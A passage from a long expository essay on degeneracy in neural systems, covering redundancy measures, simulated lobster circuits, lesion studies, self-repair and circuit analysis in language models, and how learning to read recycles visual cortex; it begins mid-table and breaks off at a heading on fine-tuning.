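| Each switch has its own lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All four switches control one lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
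| A controls the left lamp, B the right, C and D both | 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |

The middle columns give the average information in bits. In the last row, any single switch provides 1 bit. Five of the six possible pairs can produce all four combinations of the two lamps, which is 2 bits. C and D together provide only 1 bit, because they always change both lamps at once. The average for pairs is therefore 11/6 ≈ 1.83. Every group of three provides 2 bits, as do all four switches. This gives

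*R* = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) − 2 = 2

*D* = (1 − 0.5) + (1.83 − 1) + (2 − 1.5) + (2 − 2) = 1.83

Paclet and Duprat write that exact copies cancel out in the formula for degeneracy, but the single lamp with four identical switches scores 1.5, so a positive score does not rule out plain duplication. The gap between identical switches and switches with different effects widens in larger systems. A hundred switches for one lamp would score 49.5, while a hundred that each toggled a random half of 50 lamps would score about 1,250.

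Tononi and his co-authors found the same ordering in simulated neural networks. Networks without connections had zero degeneracy. Fully interconnected networks had high overlap but low degeneracy, because all their units affected the output in the same way. Degeneracy was high when many units could affect the output similarly but each also had effects of its own.

The measure can also mislead. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) applied it to networks of ten on/off units, a kind of network biologists use to model genes. Cutting connections appeared to raise degeneracy, perhaps because isolated units froze in one state and looked like units with a very stable function. When every unit was given a small chance of flipping at each step, cutting connections lowered degeneracy, as expected.

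Calculating the score for a large system is impractical. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, point out that a network of 100 components can be divided in two in roughly 2¹⁰⁰ ways, more than 10³⁰. They also object that the redundancy score is a single number and doesn't identify the redundant components, which a neurologist would also need to know.

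### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) gave the best-known demonstration of degeneracy in a neural circuit, without using these measures. They simulated the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the lobster's stomach. Their simplified version had three model cells, a pacemaker and two followers, which should fire in a fixed order.

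The three cells had seven synapses between them. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and three could take six, from no connection at all to one that almost completely controlled the receiving cell. The researchers also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other. The number of combinations is

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

They simulated all of the model circuits, and about 4 million (20%) produced bursts in the right order. To set a stricter standard, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages.

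These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of model cells. Six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. The exception was the synapse from one follower to the other, which was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance that the researchers compared differed at least threefold. (A conductance measures how easily current flows through a synapse or a type of ion channel.)

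This variety remains under a stricter definition of success. Prinz and colleagues also picked three successful circuits with different speeds and, for each one, collected all the others that matched it to within 10% on every feature. Most synapses in these groups still varied in strength over the whole range. The pacemakers varied less widely, because their own pace largely set the speed of the rhythm.

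The simulation doesn't show which of the workable circuits lobsters actually have. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues cite recordings in which the conductances of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals, so real circuits do vary, though perhaps less than the models. They also note that a real circuit has to keep working while chemicals called neuromodulators alter its neurons and synapses. Testing the models for this might have eliminated many of the 452,516.

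Differences between animals' circuits also don't give any one animal a backup. If a lobster loses a strong synapse it relies on, another lobster's ability to manage with a weak one doesn't help. The first lobster recovers only if its own circuit can shift to a different combination. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, suggests that circuits may do this when they lose a type of ion channel, but the simulations kept each circuit's properties fixed, so they could not test this.

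### The same rhythm under stress

If similar rhythms depend on different mechanisms, stress should affect them differently. Suppose one animal's rhythm depends on a process that doubles in speed when the water warms by ten degrees, and another's on a process that triples. Their rhythms could match in cold water but diverge as it warms. Bernard describes 2018 experiments by Haddad and Marder that fit this expectation. As the temperature rose, the rhythm stayed stable in some animals but not in others.

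Stress can also change neurons in ways that a recording of their rhythm would not show. Paclet and Duprat report that when researchers kept crab preparations in high potassium or at unusual temperatures, activity first became disorganized and then returned to nearly the original rhythm. But the neurons did not go back to their original conductances when normal conditions returned, and they responded differently to the next disturbance.

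Temperature affects almost everything in a circuit, so it isn't a precise test of mechanism. In 2021, Powell and colleagues did a more controlled experiment on the gastric mill circuit, which drives the teeth in a crab's stomach. They triggered its rhythm in two ways, by stimulating a neuron that projects to the circuit and by applying a peptide. The two rhythms were similar but used different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone affected them differently, although it acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. Input from a sensory neuron affected both in much the same way, so testing only that input would not have revealed that the mechanisms differed.

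These differences make averages hard to interpret. Suppose blocking a certain current reduces a rhythm by 60% in half the animals and has no effect in the other half. The average reduction is 30%, but no animal shows a 30% reduction. Bernard thinks neuroscientists too often treat such variation as measurement error.

In *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of degeneracy from single neurons and small circuits to large circuits and cognition, with examples from bacteria to humans. They define degeneracy as multiple sets of solutions with very similar performance, and see the resulting differences between individuals as raw material for evolution. This definition covers both differences between animals and alternatives within one brain, but only the latter can hide the effect of a lesion.

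### Damage without a deficit

Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why neither of the main methods of human neuroscience, brain imaging and studies of patients with brain damage, detects degeneracy by itself. Suppose that regions A and B can each support reading without the other. If both are active when healthy people read, a scan can't show whether reading needs both or only one of them. Patients who lose only A can still read, so studying them doesn't reveal that A can support reading.

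Studying many patients doesn't necessarily help. In a hypothetical group of 100 stroke patients, 20 have damage only to A, 20 only to B, 5 to both and 55 to neither. Only the 5 with damage to both have trouble reading. Of the 25 patients with damage to A, 20% are impaired, so A looks like a minor contributor. If the researchers exclude patients with damage in more than one place, which seems like good practice, nobody left in the study is impaired and the link between A and reading disappears.

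Price and Friston propose going back and forth between lesions and scans. For reading, this could work as follows.

1. Scan healthy readers to find the regions that might contribute, including A and B.
2. Find patients who have lost A but can still read, and scan them while they do it.
3. If B is active, look for patients who have lost both A and B, and test whether they can read.
4. Look for patients who have lost only B. If they can read too, A and B are probably alternatives. If they can't, reading may simply depend on B.

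Patients with exactly the right damage are rare. A magnetic pulse over B in someone who has already lost A could substitute for the third step. The same pulse in healthy people would show whether B matters when A is intact.

The second step is not conclusive on its own, because activity in a recovered patient's brain may not be what sustains the recovery. In a review of scans of people with aphasia after a stroke, Price (2005) distinguishes reorganization that supports recovery from reorganization that does not, and notes that the mechanisms depend on the task, the site of the damage and the time since the stroke. A patient who can read the day after losing A probably had an alternative all along, but if reading returns after six months, the brain may have developed one since the stroke, and A may have been necessary before it.

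Damage may also seem to have no effect because nobody gave the right test. The corpus callosum is the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. In the 1940s, cutting it seemed to have no effect on behaviour, but in the 1960s researchers found clear deficits when they presented information to one hemisphere at a time. In everyday life both hemispheres can usually get the same information through eye movements or hearing, so they seldom depend on the bundle in ways that an ordinary examination would detect. Tononi and his co-authors treat this as a case of degeneracy because the bundle's contribution overlaps with others in most situations but not all.

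Because of degeneracy, a lesion that causes no deficit is weak evidence that the damaged region plays no part in a function. But researchers can also defend any region's supposed role by assuming that there is a backup. This explanation is worth taking seriously when they identify the backup and predict a deficit from losing both.

### When two structures count as different

Degeneracy requires different structures, but whether two structures differ depends on how closely we look. No two neurons have exactly the same shape and connections, so at a fine enough level of detail, all biological backups are degenerate rather than redundant. At a coarser level, two neurons of the same type are copies. If the choice of level is arbitrary, the distinction between degeneracy and redundancy seems arbitrary too.

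Paclet and Duprat discuss an example from Albantakis and colleagues in which four neurons send signals to a fifth. In one version, any of the four can make the fifth fire on its own, and Paclet and Duprat call them redundant causes. In the other, the signals have different weights and none is strong enough alone. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the fifth neuron's threshold is 5, the combinations 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 both make it fire. Paclet and Duprat call such combinations degenerate. They point out that the four neurons are the same in both versions and only their synapses have changed. Someone who counted only cell bodies as structure would call both cases redundant.

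Tononi's measures try to avoid the problem by comparing what components do to the output instead of how they are built. But someone still has to decide what counts as one component. In the example with two lamps, suppose that we treat A and B as one component and C and D as another. The first pair provides 2 bits and the second 1 bit, so

*D* = (1.5 − 1) + (2 − 2) = 0.5

If we pair A with C and B with D instead, each pair provides 2 bits and *D* is 1. *D* was 1.83 for single switches, although the wiring is the same. Four identical switches for one lamp, grouped in pairs, also have a *D* of 0.5, so the first grouping does not distinguish partial overlap from plain copies.

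Whether a component is dispensable also depends on which output is considered. Paclet and Duprat describe a 12-neuron model of the spinal circuit that moves an elbow with two opposing muscles. Without feedback from the tendons, the model still produced smooth movements, though fewer and slower ones, but it never produced the three-burst pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements. They conclude that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation. They compare it to solubility, which is a real property of salt but exists only relative to a solvent.

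On this view, the two gastric mill rhythms are degenerate under the hormone and redundant under the sensory input. Calling them redundant seems too strong, because they use different neurons whatever the researchers do to them. It is more natural to say that the sensory input did not reveal this difference.

For questions about damage, the choice of grain is less arbitrary than the objection suggests, because the type of damage determines it. A drug that blocks one type of ion channel can affect one circuit but not another that relies on different channels, so the two count as different structures when predicting the drug's effects. A stroke that kills all the tissue in an area destroys both circuits if they lie there, however different their channels are, so neither can back up the other any more than an identical copy could.

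## Different mechanisms with the same function in trained networks

Researchers who study neural networks use "degeneracy" to describe cases where parts of one model can make up for the loss of another part, where separately trained models can solve the same task in different ways, and where several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. Only the first can protect a model from damage, and the last may depend more on how researchers search for circuits than on how the model works.

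### When later layers compensate

Backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early sign that language models can compensate for a lost part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for this compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token (the token's score before conversion to a probability), with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer can also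 disrupt later ones.

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 measures how much later parts of the model compensated. In Chinchilla, some later attention layers contributed more after an ablation, and late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of what the ablation removed.

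The researchers who found the backup heads suspected that dropout was the cause, because it trains a network to work without some of its neurons. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause. Compensation also seems wasteful, because a model never loses a layer in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favors robustness, but they did not test this. Later work suggests that much of the compensation does not involve backup components.

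### Rescaling and released suppression

Before it predicts a token, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the result for a head with nothing but this normalisation after it. In simplified form,

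change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit − (*S*/*S′*) × direct effect

where *S* is the size of the stream before the ablation and *S′* its size afterwards. Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Shrinking the stream by 2% has hidden more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for roughly 30% of compensation, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

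They describe a second by-product. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The calculation counts the 0.7 difference as compensation, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

This kind of opposition is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found it between adjacent layers in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between the layers' outputs was about −0.2, so each layer cancels about a fifth of the previous layer's output if the two outputs are the same size. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger during pretraining, so the models learned it. However, GPT-2 does not show the pattern but still compensates for lost heads.

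Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of compensation in GPT-2 XL. They ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name in a task of choosing between two names.

| Source of compensation | Logits |
|---|---|
| Weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the right name's score | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLPs | 0.51 |
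| Normalisation | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

About half of the compensation therefore came from components other than the suppressing heads. The balance differs in other models. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia models of different sizes, the 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, but the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. The smaller model had 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

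The larger model still had useful backups. In a test with somewhat more damage, the other heads' contributions rose by only 0.07 logits in total, yet preventing selected heads from responding increased the loss by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that partly cancel out. A model can therefore have backups even when the net response is small.

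### Do backups wake up?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is always the release of an opposition that was already there. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separates the two answers. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, *λ*, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

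contribution = baseline + *γλ*

Suppose a unit has a baseline of 0.5 and a *γ* of −1.5. It contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is absent and 2 when the signal is reversed. It goes from opposing the right answer to supporting it, but follows the same rule throughout. A dormant backup would instead contribute nothing until the signal fell below some threshold.

Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, though other smooth curves might have too. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases tested. This needn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because reversing a signal may not shrink the residual stream as removing a head does.

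The backups in GPT-2 small also respond gradually. Gong and colleagues report that the backups already added 0.57 to the correct name's margin in the intact model. Their contribution grew as more name movers were ablated, reaching 1.68 once all three were gone. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the model lost a further 0.57 of its margin. Normalisation doesn't explain most of the growth in the backups' importance, because about 80% of it remained when the researchers held normalisation fixed.

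Ahmad and colleagues' results are good evidence against a hidden switch, at least on the tasks they tried. They are weaker evidence against degeneracy, which requires only that a different structure can produce the function, even if it takes over gradually. The backup heads meet this condition, but normalisation and released suppression don't, because neither could supply the right name without other components. The backup heads are also more than copies of the name movers, since they have different weights, occupy later layers and normally do less of the copying.

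Rushing and Nanda suggest why the backup heads take over. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The stream may contain a signal that a name is needed, and the first head to act on it removes it. If that head is missing, the signal reaches the next head that can copy the name. This probably doesn't apply to every head, since Rushing and Nanda mention that heads detecting repeated sequences don't seem to have such backups.

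Researchers call all of this "self-repair", although the model's weights stay the same and the compensation happens within a single prediction. It is closer to lifting a cup with the other hand than to recovering from a stroke over several months.

### Two ways to add hours on a clock

Separately trained networks can also compute the same answers in different ways. The best-known example is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small transformers trained on this task place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to its value.

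In the clock algorithm, a network finds the answer by adding the two angles. This requires it to multiply, because

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

In the pizza algorithm, it takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and doubles that point's angle. For 9 and 5, the halfway point lies in the direction of 7, which is at 210 degrees. Doubling gives 420 degrees, the same as 60 degrees, where the 2 is. *The Clock and the Pizza (2023)* explains that this requires only absolute values, which a network with ReLUs can easily compute. Transformers that combine the two numbers with fixed attention use the pizza algorithm, according to *Modular addition without black-boxes (2024)*, which gives the resulting score for each possible answer *c*:

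clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle between neighbouring hours, or a multiple of it. Both formulas give the same answer the highest score, but the pizza score weakens as *a* and *b* move towards opposite sides of the circle.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
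| 4 + 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 + 3 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

For 9 and 3, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so it has no angle to double. Real networks avoid this by using several circles with different values of *w*, so numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually closer together on another.

Whether these are two mechanisms depends on how much detail we include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks gives high scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one that gets high scores from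 every group. In one pizza network with 59 numbers, one group's high-scoring answers were about 3.9 apart. The general description explains how both kinds of network find the answer, but we need the more detailed one to predict which sums will give a pizza network its weakest scores.

### What makes solutions more or less varied

Neuroscientists often model brain circuits with recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks (2021)* reports that such networks can develop qualitatively different solutions to the same task even when their training settings are identical. Analysing one trained network may therefore reveal little about how others solve the task.

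In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what affects this variety. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including holding signals in memory and tracking position, and compared the networks' activity, weights and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

| Change | Behaviour | Activity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
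| More complex task | Mixed | Less varied | More varied |
| Stronger feature learning | Mixed | Less varied | More varied |
| Larger network | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalties that favour simpler connections | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal representations, rather than only how the network uses its initial ones. It has opposite effects on degeneracy in activity and in weights, so how degenerate these networks are depends on which of the two is measured. A demanding task may leave fewer workable patterns of activity while still allowing many sets of weights to produce them. The result for larger networks is more surprising, since we might expect extra neurons to allow more solutions.

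A network's solution also depends on which resources it has to limit. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks (2026)*, a model that had to remember a stimulus while limiting its weights learned a minimal solution in which the input, memory and output all used one shared direction of activity. When it had to limit its activity instead, it used more complex connections to amplify the stimulus briefly and spread it over many patterns. Brains have to limit both connections and activity, so a network trained without these limits may settle on a solution that brains would not use.

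Some parts of a solution can be more predictable than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks (2026)* found that networks trained on one task developed several different internal structures, and compared this to biological degeneracy. In most training runs, however, the neurons producing one of the rhythms formed a relatively independent group. As with the simulated lobster circuits, variety between networks doesn't give any single network a backup mechanism.

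### Several explanations of one network

Even for a single network, researchers can find several explanations that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

The researchers found that the usual standards did not single out one explanation. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in each circuit had several valid interpretations. The researchers also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. This test was demanding, because changing a step of the algorithm always had to produce the same output as changing the corresponding neurons. More than one algorithm still passed, and each could be located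 in more than one place.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the number of its two inputs that are on. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we raise the threshold to 1.5, it computes AND. The neuron's activations are the same under both interpretations.

Several circuits can also fit because the network has more than one mechanism for the same function. In the earlier table of components and functions, either B or C was enough for Y, so a circuit containing only B explains Y, and so does one containing only C. Ablating both B and C would reveal these alternatives. The number of explanations that fit therefore doesn't tell us how many mechanisms a network has.

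Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique, since an explanation might be good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. But two circuits that fit equally well can lead to different predictions about damage. For example, the circuit with only B wrongly implies that losing B would eliminate Y.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied the problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", a model should predict "D". The researchers varied only the words, drawing them from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times per model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

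Circuits from the same band shared more connections than circuits from different bands, and in the larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words differently.

Tests of function didn't support this. In the largest model, the connections shared by every condition recovered only about 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the connections classed as specific to one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Only 21% to 27% of the connections in that model's circuits appeared in all three searches of the same band, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's data. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

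Bayat Makou and colleagues think small differences in word frequency affect which of several usable connections the search keeps. This fits the earlier point that if a search discards connections as it goes, it removes whichever alternative it tests first. So the differences between circuits may reflect real alternatives inside the model, even though they don't reflect separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

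The same tests did find a difference in small models trained to follow two rules with separate components, so they can detect specialization. They could still miss specialization at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component. When checking a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those rejected during the search. In the largest model, this looser test raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points and made the core look more complete than it was.

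### Degeneracy in the loss landscape

"Degeneracy" has yet another meaning in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. There, a network is degenerate if its parameters can change in some direction without changing the function it computes. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and should return the input unchanged. Every pair with *ab* = 1 works, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.5, so the best solutions form a curve instead of a single point.

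The theory measures how much of the parameter space around such solutions also has low error. With a squared error of (*ab* − 1)², the parameters with an error below a small value *ε* form a band around the curve, and the band's width is proportional to √*ε*. If *a* and *b* each had to equal 1, with an error of (*a* − 1)² + (*b* − 1)², the low-error parameters would form a disc with an area proportional to *ε*. Making *ε* a hundred times smaller shrinks the band to a tenth of its area and the disc to a hundredth. The exponents, ½ for the band and 1 for the disc, are the models' learning coefficients. A lower coefficient means that more of the parameter space gives nearly the best result, and it is used to predict which solutions a statistical learner will favour.

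Different weights can compute the same function without giving the network a backup. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change freely, but the neuron contributes nothing and couldn't replace another. Two identical neurons may also contribute equally to an output, with outgoing weights of 0.5 each. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the function the same, but losing the first neuron now removes 90% of their combined output instead of half. The two versions behave differently only when damaged, much as two lobster circuits with the same rhythm can respond differently to warm water.

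## Learning to read and fine-tuning

When a trained system learns a new skill, researchers can see how a part gains a second function and what happens to its first. Children learn to read with a visual system that already recognizes faces and objects. Fine-tuning similarly takes a trained neural network and trains it further on a new task. In both cases, the new skill has to use parts that earlier learning has shaped.

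### Why reading has to borrow

People have been writing for only about 5,000 years. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, points out that this is too short for evolution to have produced a brain system for recognizing written words. Yet when people learn to read, almost the same place in the left fusiform gyrus comes to respond strongly to writing in everyone. This place is called the visual word form area, a name Price and Friston thought too specific.

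Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that reading takes over cortex whose existing properties suit it, a process they called neuronal recycling. Ventura lists three such properties. This cortex is biased towards the centre of gaze, where people see the fine detail that distinguishes letters. It lies on a pathway along which responses depend less and less on an object's size and position, which helps readers recognize a word wherever it appears. It also has relatively direct connections to the language areas.

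If the recycling hypothesis is right, the old properties of the cortex should constrain where reading can develop, and reading may weaken whatever the cortex did before. The second prediction separates recycling from the broader idea of reuse. Anderson thinks circuits often gain a new use without losing the old one, and with little local change, because they only need new connections to other circuits. The recycling hypothesis predicts that the tissue itself changes, which makes a loss more likely.

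### Adults who learned late or never

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults without attending school, and 31 had learned at school as children. Including the late learners made it possible to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, which earlier studies could not do because they had mostly compared schooled and unschooled people.

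The visual word form area's response to strings of letters rose steeply with reading skill, which accounted for 46.5% of the variation in this response between people. The area also responded strongly to faces and tools, so it was not exclusive to reading.

The signs of competition were weaker. Responses to checkerboards fell slightly as reading skill increased. Responses to faces were lower in schooled readers than in illiterate people of similar social background, but the trend across all 63 people was not statistically significant. The researchers also located the point near the word area where each person responded most strongly to faces. Responses at that point and in the tissue immediately around it were about the same however well people read. Responses to faces declined with reading skill only further out. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that reading does not remove the centre of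 a face or house area, but hinders its expansion into neighbouring cortex.

The reduced response to faces was particularly clear in people who had gone to school as children. Late learners showed nearly all the other effects of literacy, so competition with faces may depend on learning to read while the visual cortex is still changing rapidly. But the late learners read only moderately well, and more practice might have produced the same reduction.

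Most of the changes were increases in brain response. Better readers had stronger responses to nearly every kind of picture in part of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. Their primary visual cortex also responded more to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, as one might expect from practice reading horizontal lines of text. An area just behind the primary auditory cortex responded about twice as strongly to speech in literate people as in illiterate people.

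### What the tissue did before

Comparing different adults cannot show what a piece of cortex did before its owner could read, so Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. According to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025), the voxels that would later prefer words had only weak preferences at first, in some cases for tools but not for faces. The researchers therefore revised the theory to propose that word recognition takes over weakly committed cortex on the left and blocks face areas from growing into it, which leaves face processing stronger on the right.

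Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development*, followed 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the start, for up to five years, with 128 scanning sessions in total. The children saw pictures from ten categories, including limbs, which the 2018 study had left out. Between the ages of 5–9 and 13–17, the volume of word-selective cortex on the left roughly doubled, from about 500 to 1,000 cubic millimetres, while the volume of limb-selective cortex halved. In the tissue that became word-selective, the youngest children had a mild preference for limbs and responded less to faces than to other things. By their teens, the limb preference had gone. Reading therefore seems to recycle cortex that preferred limbs, contrary to the original prediction about faces.

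Selectivity is a comparison between responses, so a patch of cortex can change its preference without responding less to what it used to prefer. Suppose a patch's response to limbs is 3 at both age six and age fourteen, while its response to words rises from 1 to 5. Its preference has switched to words, but it responds to limbs as strongly as before. The new word areas looked rather like this. Their responses to words increased, and Nordt and colleagues found no significant fall in their responses to limbs. The increase for words doesn't fully explain the decline in limb selectivity, which occurred even when the researchers left words out of the comparison. Responses to string instruments also rose. In the shrinking limb area, by contrast, responses to limbs fell while responses to adult faces rose. "Recycling" covers both cases, but only the change in the limb area is clearly a replacement.

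The loss may have happened because children look at hands less as they grow up, rather than because they learn to read. Toddlers spend a lot of time looking at hands, and Nordt and colleagues suggest that the cortex adjusts as faces and words become more important to older children. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (2026) reports a similar decline in a different part of the visual system, and cites eye-tracking studies in which children looked more at hands and adults looked more at text. Looking at hands less could shrink limb areas on both sides of the brain without any competition from words, but it would not explain why they shrink more on the left, where the word area develops.

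An experiment can separate the effects of learning to read from those of growing older. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024), researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or spoken language, and measured the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity before and after. The two kinds of lessons affected the visual cortex differently, but there was no clear trade-off between responses to words and those to faces or objects. The study covered only the first stage of learning to read, so it does not rule out a slower competition over several years.

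Even if areas do compete for space, people's abilities may not suffer. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* tested 97 literate, barely literate and illiterate people from the same social background. Those who had learned to read were better at recognizing objects, even after adjustments for general cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. This is a correlation, but it is the opposite of what harmful competition would produce. *Longitudinal development of category representations in ventral temporal cortex* (2023) looked at patterns across many voxels instead of the size of each area. As children grew older, the patterns for words became more distinct in the left hemisphere, and those for faces in both hemispheres. Children with more distinct patterns tended to recognize words and faces better.

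### Teaching an image network to read

Researchers can't raise a child without faces or text to study the effect on the cortex, but they can control all of a neural network's training data. Hannagan and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on objects and then on written words. CEA's *CNN accounting for emergence of specific region underlying orthographic coding* reports that a small set of units became selective for words, and that disabling them impaired reading but not the recognition of other things.

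Hannagan and colleagues also used the network to test whether connections could determine where reading develops. In one version, every unit in the last internal layer connected to all the outputs. In the other, only some of those units connected to the word outputs, much as only some visual cortex has direct connections to language areas. The second version resembled the human word area more closely. This shows that biased connections can produce a specialized group of units in a predictable place, but because the researchers built the bias in, it doesn't show that the brain relies on such connections.

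In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) followed this up with a network whose layers roughly correspond to stages of the primate visual system. They first trained it on 1,000 image categories. They then trained some copies on the same images plus 1,000 written words, and "illiterate" copies on the images alone for just as long.

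| | Illiterate networks | Literate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Word-selective units near the output | about 4 | 40 to 100 |
| Accuracy on images | 36.8% | 36.4% |

The literate networks learned to identify about 88% of French words in unfamiliar sizes, fonts and positions, with almost no loss in object recognition. Networks trained on two languages reused units for both. In networks trained on French and English, practically every unit selective for one language also responded to the other. In those trained on English and Chinese, 84% of the English-selective units responded to Chinese, and 75% of the Chinese-selective units responded to English.

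The changes were less widespread in the networks than in people. Literate networks separated pairs of letters better than illiterate ones did only in the layer that corresponds to V4 and in later layers, whereas literacy in the Portuguese and Brazilian adults was associated with changes as early as the primary visual cortex.

The lack of competition is less surprising given that the literate networks kept training on images while they learned words. Any change that damaged object recognition therefore also raised their error. Children likewise keep seeing faces and hands while they learn to read. These results show that one system can support both skills, but not that the old skill would survive without practice.

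### What fine-tuning changes in a language model

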